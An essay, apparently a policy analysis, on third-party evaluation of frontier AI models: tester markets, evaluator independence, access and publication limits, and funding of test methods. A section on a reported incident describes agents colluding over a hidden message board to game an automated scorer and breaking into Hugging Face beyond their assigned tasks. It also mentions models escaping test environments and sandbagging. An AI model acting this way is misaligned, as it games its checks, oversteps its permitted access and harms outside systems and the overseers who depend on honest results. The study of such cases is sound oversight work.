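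Variety is the most persuasive of the three arguments, because experts disagree about how to test. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories, although the effects were small on average. Chiodo concludes that testers must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling real conversations is enough, because it cannot reveal new problems before they happen. As long as nobody knows which approach will work better, it makes sense to fund both.

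But this benefit requires several testers to examine the same model. If two testers work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. If each developer hires only one tester, the chance stays at 60% for every model, however many methods exist across the industry. The accord calls for one external auditor or evaluator per company. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired several, but mostly to test different subjects.

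### Choosing the most lenient tester

Variety among testers can do harm when developers choose who tests their models. Suppose an accreditor has approved three testers, whose chances of finding a serious flaw are 80%, 60% and 30%. A developer in a hurry to release its model will prefer the third. The more careful testers then lose customers and have to relax their standards or leave the market. Licensing across borders could make this worse, because a tester might seek its licence in the country with the loosest rules and rely on other countries to recognise it.

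Lenient testing is unusually hard to spot in this field, because a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities can come from weak elicitation as easily as from a harmless model.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study regulatory markets. In its model, a private regulator decides whether to pay for good detection, and AI companies see that decision before choosing whether to develop safely. Good detection costs the regulator more than it earns, so without government incentives regulators settle for poor detection, even when society would gain from better detection. Because the model matches companies with regulators, this happens even when no company seeks out a lenient one.

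Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" incentives, under which the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Paying every regulator a flat fee does not help, because careless regulators collect it too. A bounty for each unsafe company caught would leave good regulators with nothing, because the companies they oversee behave safely.

A simplified calculation shows how much the government must pay to make careful testing more profitable than careless testing. Let *c* be the extra cost of good testing, *g* the government's payment, and *q* the chance that the government discovers a missed violation. A careful regulator, whose clients behave safely, keeps *g* − *c*, while a careless one, whose clients do not, keeps *g*(1 − *q*) on average. Careful testing is therefore more profitable only if *gq* is greater than *c*. The government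 must pay more than twice the extra cost of good testing if it discovers half of all missed violations, and more than ten times that cost if it discovers a tenth.

The model differs greatly from the actual market. It has 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy whatever succeeds, whereas the accord has six companies and perhaps a dozen plausible evaluators. But the lesson about *q* doesn't depend on those numbers. As Bova and colleagues say, a private market still needs a state that can find out when a tester has failed.

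Defenders of a market reply that accreditation keeps out lenient testers. It will keep out the worst, such as firms with no relevant staff, but to catch a qualified firm that isn't trying hard, an accreditor has to do more than inspect its paperwork. Accreditors check medical laboratories by sending them samples with known contents. An AI accreditor could similarly plant hidden flaws in a model and see which testers find them. Testers would have to mistake this model for a customer's, or they would save their best work for it.

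The accreditor must also be willing to withdraw its approval. If only three or four firms can test a frontier model, removing one could leave developers waiting months for a replacement, and the firms would doubt that the accreditor would do it. The threat of withdrawal becomes more credible as the market grows, so accreditation would be weakest in its early years.

Liability could make developers want a good test, because a developer that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to find flaws before release, and a lenient report does not reduce what it owes. This argument fails if the report protects the developer in court, as a certificate would have under SB 813 as introduced. The developer would then have good reason to buy the cheapest certificate that a court would accept. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed is better designed in this respect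 because it includes liability for severe harms and offers no blanket protection.

Suing the testers is less promising. A small evaluator with $20 million in assets cannot pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the prospect of damages above $20 million gives it no further reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit, and insurers would have their own reasons to check the quality of the tests, but they have few past losses on which to base premiums.

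Developers don't always want leniency. The accord would have let Anthropic and OpenAI hire almost anyone, and both chose METR, which takes no funding from frontier developers. Their choice is good evidence that reputation matters to some companies, since customers and governments value a report from a respected evaluator more than one from an unknown firm. But these two companies were the first to volunteer. The choices of the other four signatories will be a better test, and a law would also have to deal with developers that never wanted an auditor.

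The most direct remedy is to take the choice of tester away from the developer. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) could list only six outside evaluators of such risks, and they worried about perverse incentives. They proposed an international body to coordinate the work. If it assigned evaluators to models, a developer could not choose a lenient one. But developers would be members, so they might use the body's rules to regain some influence over the choice. A government accreditor could assign testers from its approved list without giving developers a vote.

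## Whether private evaluators can be independent of the developers they test

Even if a government accreditor assigned testers to models, the testers would still need the developers' cooperation. A developer can withdraw access, block publication, or employ the tester's friends and former colleagues. It may also be paying for the work. METR takes no money from developers, but its experience shows how much pressure remains.

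### Access on the developer's terms

Developers say they control access mainly for security and good test design. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says they bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. The Forum recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary, and only after they have shown they can protect it. This is reasonable, because every outsider with deep access gives thieves another target. But the developer decides how much information is necessary, and it has to decide before the assessor has found anything.

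OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes fairly generous access for outside evaluators. The company has given them early versions of its models, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and has let several organisations read the models' written reasoning, which can show that a model is underperforming on purpose. By default, though, OpenAI offers only models and information that it intends for the public or for production, and it provides more when it judges that a test requires it.

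Evaluators describe the same discretion less favourably. Axios reported in July 2026 that, besides facing shrinking testing windows, they often share one connection to a model with other testers, and its usage cap keeps them from running large evaluations before release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

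Even an established evaluator like METR depends heavily on developers' cooperation. METR lists 15 evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and it worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. An evaluator can test a released model without permission, but only once the public also has access to it.

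When the evidence never leaves the company, outsiders have to rely on what the company discloses. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that research models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. But nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified these events.

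By deciding who gets access, developers also influence who becomes an evaluator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without existing relationships with companies had limited access. If that is still true, the evaluators with the most experience of unreleased models will tend to be those with the closest ties to developers.

### Approval before publication

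Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, which reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published define both an evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An evaluator may use its work in non-commercial research if it discloses no confidential information and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

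The restrictions are tightest for models that the public cannot use. Everything such a model produces in a test is confidential. Under the contract, whether a model is "non-public" depends on its status on the date of the proposed publication, so some material stops being confidential once the model is released. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

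A developer has good reasons to see a draft of an evaluator's report, since evaluators make mistakes and a report on biological weapons could give away dangerous details. A right to comment would meet most of these concerns and still let the evaluator publish over the company's objection, which a right of approval does not. OpenAI points to reports on its models that METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular published after its review. These reports show that OpenAI does give approval, but not how often it refuses or what evaluators leave out to get it.

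Developers can influence what the public learns about their models without blocking anything. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they choose who gets access and which results to feature in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. He adds that alarming findings can suit a developer, because a model that schemes or hacks well also looks powerful. So the pressure on evaluators isn't always to produce reassuring results.

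The promises of employee-like access in September 2026 left open whether private evaluators can be independent of developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten these evaluators' independence.

Evaluators also keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that it sorts information about its relationships with developers, its non-public access and its funding into six levels of confidentiality, the lowest of which is public. Developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models with an evaluator that leaked, but outsiders can't judge how a relationship affects an evaluator's independence if they don't know it exists.

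### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, so many agents had been given an impossible task and began looking for ways to cheat.

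The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it.

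About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, so it was the kind of model that OpenAI's default terms would keep from evaluators.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, how they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

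The agreement excluded from METR's assessment several things the public might most want to know: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

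In its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that the assessment by METR and Redwood had informed its analysis. But METR had not seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. METR's involvement therefore does not support OpenAI's explanation of the failed safeguards.

### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure that evaluation results are useful, a problem that promises of access don't solve. As the title implies, giving an evaluator access doesn't by itself establish anything about a model. The evaluator also needs the right data, a way to check that the data are complete, and enough time to understand them.

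METR's first two visits show how access can fall short. The investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search may have missed agents that used the message board for other purposes. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had accessed the board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded from this that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

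The extra time mattered as much as the data. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term the agents used constantly, meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, one of the main organisers of the cheating. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the investigators would have misunderstood an important part of what happened.

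The investigation still had weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. The investigators also could not query the research model, which OpenAI had shut down, or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems.

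*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by members of an international network of government testers on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to report enough for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. METR did this well by listing what was out of scope, what it couldn't check and where its tools had failed, so readers can see which conclusions rest on METR's own checks and which rest on what OpenAI told it.

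OpenAI still controlled part of what readers saw. METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report, and cut some context about how the research model was trained. METR said the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the published report noted otherwise.

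A footnote gives more direct evidence of pressure. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations, it admitted, affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator trying to please its host would probably have left the footnote out. Even so, it shows that dependence on access can affect a report when the developer has paid no fee and made no threat. (OpenAI did provide free use of its models for the analysis, worth around $400,000.)

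OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, gave them more data when they asked and let nine researchers answer their questions. But it did all this by choice, and a company with more to hide could have stopped cooperating after the first two days.

### Spouses, friends and former colleagues

Critics of the investigation also pointed to personal ties between evaluators and developers. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work.

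METR replied that Christiano, the investigator's husband, had joined OpenAI's board only after the investigation ended. Under a stricter rule, it would also matter when discussions about the seat began, because board appointments take time to arrange. Curi's report contains no evidence that those discussions overlapped with the investigation.

An evaluator's link to effective altruism is only weak evidence that it favours the developer it tests. Many people in the movement fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that fear could make an evaluator too harsh as easily as too lenient. Such links are still a reason to want evaluators with varied outlooks.

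Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed conflict-of-interest rules like those for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally count as conflicted. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic could revoke METR's access anyway.

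The comparison with accountants is fair, but accounting has many more qualified people. METR lists about 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This explains why evaluators have ties to developers and why excluding everyone with such ties would shrink an already small pool, but it doesn't make a person who shares an office with a developer's staff any more impartial.

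METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a finding, but they can only guess how much a friendship affected it. Keeping people off assessments of companies where they have close ties would do more than disclosure. For example, a former Anthropic employee could work on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI might then suspect a bias in favour of Anthropic.

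The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of developers and published a standard, AEF-1. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions whether the members meet that description. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani's case links two evaluators, so it suggests that evaluators' views may be less varied than their number implies, rather than that either is lenient towards OpenAI.

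In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and is lenient about family and friends. The gap over job offers is probably the easiest to close, since an evaluator could require its staff to report any approach from a developer during an assessment and to wait some months before taking a job there. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. No rule that evaluators write for themselves could do so, because the developers control the access.

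State institutes have personal ties to developers too. AISI recruited some of its first researchers from AI companies, and CAISI briefly had a former Anthropic employee as director. A government can impose stricter rules on its own staff, but it hires from the same small field as private evaluators.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An evaluator can be independent and still have no effect. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to find out how often companies act on outsiders' findings. Casper had worked on Brundage and colleagues' proposal for independent audits, so he already supported stronger outside scrutiny.

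The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The team kept the 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. It then searched public documents for signs that companies or policymakers had responded.

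Of the study's 211 findings, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to only 25 of those 179, leaving 154 (86%) without one. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These numbers depend heavily on the definition of a response. The company had to document a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Several teams may also report similar weaknesses, and a company might credit only one of them. The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14%, though the study can't show by how much.

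Another limit could bias the study in the opposite direction. It covers only published findings, and developers have some control over what evaluators publish. If a company blocked a damaging finding and then ignored it, the finding would not be in the sample. The study appropriately concludes only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

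The sample includes reports by government institutes, but the overall figure doesn't measure how companies respond to those reports. Suppose state institutes had produced 30 of the 179 significant findings. All 25 documented responses might have been to those findings, a response rate of 83%, or none might have been. The result applies to state testers only if companies respond to them about as rarely as they respond to everyone else.

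Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a company to fix anything, but a government can put pressure on a company in other ways. A private company found the gap in Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but the export directive made it urgent for Anthropic to close it. This suggests that a developer's response may depend less on who ran the test than on what will happen if it does nothing.

The absence of a public response may also mean something different for state testers than for others. AISI sends its findings to developers privately, often before a release, so a company can fix a flaw without mentioning it in public. An academic who tests a released model may have no private channel. A good comparison would need the institutes' own records of what they reported and what the developer did next.

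### Access guaranteed by government

If developers' control over access causes many of these problems, a government could take that control away. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposes that the US government secure private evaluators' access to frontier developers. The evaluators would investigate serious incidents and keep a few people permanently inside each company to read its internal messages and logs and question its executives. If something looked dangerous, they could report it directly to officials with the power to act.

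Leicht prefers private evaluators to civil servants partly because the government lacks the expertise and its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy. An independent organisation could work for whichever department wins. He also thinks government officials working inside private companies would be too intrusive, and that developers' staff would talk more freely to evaluators they already know.

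Leicht would like Congress to pass a law but doubts that it will act in time. In the meantime, he proposes that the White House announce that it expects companies to admit evaluators, and that officials call any that hold back. He expects the companies to comply rather than risk their share offerings or their relations with the administration. Contracts, an industry body with agreed standards or legislation could follow.

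Guaranteed access would directly address Chan's complaint. An evaluator that a developer can't turn away has less reason to soften a report, and Leicht expects evaluators to become more adversarial as their official authority grows. Incident investigations would benefit most, because the developer could no longer decide whether one takes place.

The weakest part of this arrangement is that no law backs it. Leicht himself doubts that government by telephone call is quite constitutional, and says it trades one objectionable concentration of power for another. Evaluators would depend on the administration's goodwill instead of the developer's. An official could protect a favoured company by not making the call. The halt to CAISI's public reports shows that this administration is willing to keep findings about AI models from the public.

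Leicht also concedes that evaluators may grow too close to the people they watch. Gyges objects to the same familiarity that Leicht counts as a qualification. Leicht suggests rotating evaluators between companies and having the government oversee them. But oversight takes technical staff, and he favors private evaluators partly because the government is short of such staff. He answers that checking evaluators is easier than checking the training of a frontier model, which is true, but it still takes people with the skills to do it.

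There are also too few organisations for the job. Leicht considers METR the closest to a complete investigator, and sees Apollo Research as moving towards that and several others as able to do only part of the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the early assessments inside companies as short and narrow, involving few evaluators. The government would therefore face the same difficulty as an accreditor with only a few approved firms, and could hardly exclude METR over a conflict of interest.

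Guaranteed access does not guarantee publication either. Leicht's evaluators would report to the government, which might keep their findings secret. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigations more like those the National Transportation Safety Board conducts into American air crashes. Investigators would have full access and editorial independence, and a law could require companies to submit to an investigation after any incident above a set severity. Under such a law, METR could have chosen its own dates, examined how the agents' behaviour arose in training and quoted as much of their reasoning as it thought necessary. The law would still have to protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but a judge or an independent official, rather than the company under investigation, could have the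 final say on disputed passages.

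## Test methods as a public good

Even an evaluator with guaranteed access needs a good test to run. Devising one can take months of expert work, but other evaluators can often copy it with little effort. Economists expect markets to supply too few goods like this, which would give governments a reason to pay for test methods.

### Why a market may supply too few

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning its supplier cannot easily keep out people who do not pay. A published technique for drawing out a model's hacking ability is both. Evaluators in Nairobi and London can use it at the same time, without having to pay the person who developed it.

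Suppose a new test method costs $3 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of five users. Developing it would leave them $2 million better off in total, but no single user will pay $3 million for something worth $1 million to it. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $600,000 and gain $400,000. But a user who expects the others to go ahead anyway does better by paying nothing and still getting the full $1 million benefit. If all five think this way, nobody develops the method.

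The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in the 1950s how much of a public good a society should supply. Because everyone uses the same unit, their benefits have to be added together. Supply should grow until the benefit of one more unit, summed over all *n* users, equals the cost of providing it:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Suppose that each additional method would again cost $3 million, and that a second would be worth $700,000 to each of the five users and a third $500,000. The second is worth $3.5 million in total and the third $2.5 million, so the users should have two methods, but they would get none if they bought separately.

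The problem disappears if one user values a method enough to pay for it alone. A developer that stands to gain $4 million from a method will spend $3 million on it whatever the others do, and if it publishes the method, the others benefit too. The five users could also sign a contract under which each pays $600,000 only if all the others pay. Refusing to pay would then stop the project, so nobody could gain by refusing. Such a deal is much more realistic among a few frontier developers than among thousands of households. But developers would fund the tests they wanted, and much of the benefit of a good bioweapons test goes to the public, who would have no part in the contract.

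*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to benchmarks. In its model, a producer invests an amount *I* in a benchmark at a cost *C*(*I*), and society gains *V*(*B*) from the benchmark's validity, *B*. Investment should continue until the extra benefit to society equals the extra cost, or *V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*). A private producer captures only a share α of the benefit, so it stops earlier, where α*V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*). In the five-user example, α is one fifth for a user that develops the method and shares it free with the others.

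This conclusion follows from the assumption that α is below 1, so the practical disagreement is about how far below 1 it is. A company that wins customers by publishing good benchmarks may capture much more than a fifth of the benchmarks' value.

### Tools, findings and published benchmarks

Software for running tests is non-rival, but its owner can exclude people from using it, as a company could choose to do. AISI instead released its testing software, Inspect, for free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*.

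Findings about how to measure are harder to keep exclusive. If a researcher publishes evidence that a certain prompt makes models look weaker than they are, every evaluator can stop using that prompt. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda, describes scientific knowledge as a public good that markets do not naturally supply efficiently, and says a scattering of public and private institutions won't either. Public money alone is not enough, because somebody still has to notice which methods are missing.

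A published benchmark starts out as a public good but becomes less useful as its questions become predictable. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question's power to tell models apart is φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), where θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot tell them apart. The variable *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, perhaps because it appeared in training data. Even when θ equals *c*, a question with a *z* of 0.8 has only a fifth of the power it would have if *z* were 0.

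A benchmark's validity, *B*, is the sum of its questions, weighted by importance. The variance of the random noise in its scores is proportional to 1/*B*², so halving the validity quadruples the variance. Benchmarks can lose validity quickly. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models overtook people within 18 months.

Replacements also get harder to write as models improve, because fewer experts can write a question that is difficult for the best models. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises at an increasing rate. Their data on more than 1,000 professionals, from the labour platform micro1, support part of this, since evaluators whose judgement is hardest to reduce to rules are paid more.

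Cybersecurity tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious software vulnerabilities that nobody had published. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, $3 million would buy 30 to 60 vulnerabilities, without covering the work of building the test. The public would also be at risk, because software makers can't fix flaws that an evaluator keeps secret.

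### Sharing secret questions

As with the nuclear tests, evaluators keep questions secret partly so models cannot learn the answers in training. Scale's Max Fenkell gave FedScoop this reason for withholding the data behind DualChem, the chemistry benchmark Scale built with CAISI. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it.

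Two evaluators can use the same secret questions without getting in each other's way, so the questions are still largely non-rival. But they stay useful only if the owner keeps most people from seeing them. Economists use the term "club good" for something that members can share but outsiders can't use. Each new member makes a leak more likely. If every member independently has a 2% chance of leaking the questions in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 10% with five members and about 45% with 30.

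The owner of secret questions can exclude anyone who doesn't pay, so a market has a better chance of supplying secret questions than published ones, but it can still fail. Suppose that five users value a secret test at $2 million, $1.2 million, $800,000, $500,000 and $500,000. The total is $5 million, as before, and the test again costs $3 million. The most the owner can raise with a single price is $2.5 million, by charging all five users $500,000. The owner could negotiate a separate price with each user, but then each would have a reason to understate what the test is worth to it.

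A government can instead keep the test questions private and offer scoring as a service. Defense One (2026) reported that NIST had launched a voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which gives researchers an isolated environment for testing models on data they have not seen. It began with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover the main frontier risks. Still, a small evaluator could get a trustworthy score this way without paying for or guarding its own secret test set.

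The model's developer is the hardest party to keep out, because the questions usually have to pass through its servers. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that the developer could record the questions and later train on them. They say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully withheld one. A secret test can therefore lose some of its secrecy each time an evaluator uses it, so it resembles a good that is used up more than it resembles a club good.

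Developers also have secrets, including model weights, training data and details of their safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, which exists when the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private.

Checking for contamination, for example, means comparing the test questions with the model's training data, but neither the evaluator nor the developer wants to hand over their material. In principle, cryptography could let them learn how many questions match without either side seeing what the other holds. Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptographic and hardware-based solutions of this kind, but they find that existing arrangements for outside access rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. Research on this problem would itself be a public good, since every evaluator with a secret test could use the results.

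Keeping a benchmark secret doesn't always make it more informative. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers, funders, a regulator and the media over 40 monthly rounds. The developers could not see exactly how much weight each benchmark gave to abilities such as coding or safety, but they could learn from their scores and invest accordingly. Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private version rewarded. Customer satisfaction does not show that a model is safe, and Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses. Still, the results plausibly suggest that keeping a badly designed test secret will not fix it.

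Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current test questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing, checking and scoring them. Outsiders could then judge whether the method was sound without being able to train a model on the test. But they could not catch a wrong answer in the marking scheme, so someone trustworthy with access to the questions would have to check them.

### What states have supplied

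AISI's Inspect is the clearest case of a state supplying a public good for AI testing. Its documentation, *Inspect*, describes three main parts. A dataset holds the questions and the correct answers or marking guidance. A solver puts each question to the model, and may also give it tools or tell it to reason step by step. A scorer then marks the result. In one example, the dataset contains short stories in which someone moves an object while another person is out of the room, and the model has to work out where the absent person will look for it. An evaluator can run the same script on models from different developers by changing one setting, which makes the scores easier to compare.

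There is good evidence that organisations other than AISI use Inspect. According to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software, citing features that would have taken it months to build. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built an open-source platform on top of it and contributes to the code, and other governments have adopted Inspect too. AISI chose these examples and would naturally choose satisfied users, but Apollo gave up a working system, which is stronger evidence than praise.

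The number of contributors has also grown, from more than 50 in 2024, by the AI Security Institute's count, to more than 240 in a later count. The 2024 contributors included other state institutes and frontier developers. These figures do not measure how many people use the software, but they show that outsiders are improving something AISI paid to start. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

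The playbook covers the less visible work around a test, such as isolating dangerous code, controlling the cost of calls to models and running large models on supercomputers. AISI writes that every team attempting serious evaluation develops much of this from scratch. Several organisations therefore pay for work they could have shared, which is the waste to expect if test methods are a public good. AISI has also released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Better tools of this kind would be valuable, because METR had to rely on one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to read most of its transcripts.

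In the United States, CAISI also released a draft guide to running automated benchmarks on language models in early 2026 and asked for public comments, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

Governments have also tried to agree on good practice. The international network of institutes now has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post on AISI's website, lists eight areas of agreement. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, check transcripts for problems, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

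Much of this is basic advice that careful evaluators already follow, and it is hard to tell whether the network has changed anyone's practice. Its members also agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat a test, but they did not settle how much evaluators should share when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. This is the hardest question here, because the most valuable methods are often the most dangerous to publish.

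State testing doesn't always produce anything others can use. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the White House's unpublished framework would hide its criteria and the reasoning behind its decisions. Other evaluators would then have no method to copy.

### Free publication by private testers

Private organisations give away methods and results too. Besides its open-source platform, METR publishes reports that explain how it tested a model. In December 2026 Gray Swan, which sells AI security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public record of its safety tests. It had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks on subjects such as chemical weapons, manipulation and cheating by agents. Anyone may reuse the charts and their data if they credit Gray Swan, but the company keeps its test questions private.

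This is a large contribution. The tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes through public competitions to find new attacks. In the November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and about 2.8% of the attempts worked.

These organisations have different reasons to publish. METR takes no money from frontier developers, so it depends on other funders to offer its methods for free. A security company like Gray Swan can win customers when its tests attract attention, because a developer with a poor score may want to buy protection. In Esposito and Zhang's model, publicity raises α. This commercial incentive could also influence which tests the company runs, since it gains most from publicising problems it can help solve. Developers may contribute as well. A change log entry of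 2 December mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, but not what Meta did.

The public-good argument predicts that a market will supply too little, rather than nothing, so these examples don't refute it. Free work by a charity is also weak evidence about markets, because donors fund it on purpose. But the examples refute the stronger claim that only a state will publish useful methods. They also weaken the case for public money where a company or donor already does the same work well, because a government that ignored that work could end up paying to duplicate something free.

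The remaining shortage is likely to be in test methods that bring their makers neither customers nor recognition. Krier and Wang argue in *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* that industry favours benchmarks that make products more useful in the short term, while universities reward specialised tasks that suit publication. Checking whether an old benchmark still works or replicating someone else's test serves neither purpose well, although a replication may be worth more to the public than another new benchmark.

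### Paying for methods without running the tests

A government can fund the development of test methods without doing the testing itself. It could offer grants, prizes or contracts on the condition that recipients publish their software and procedures.

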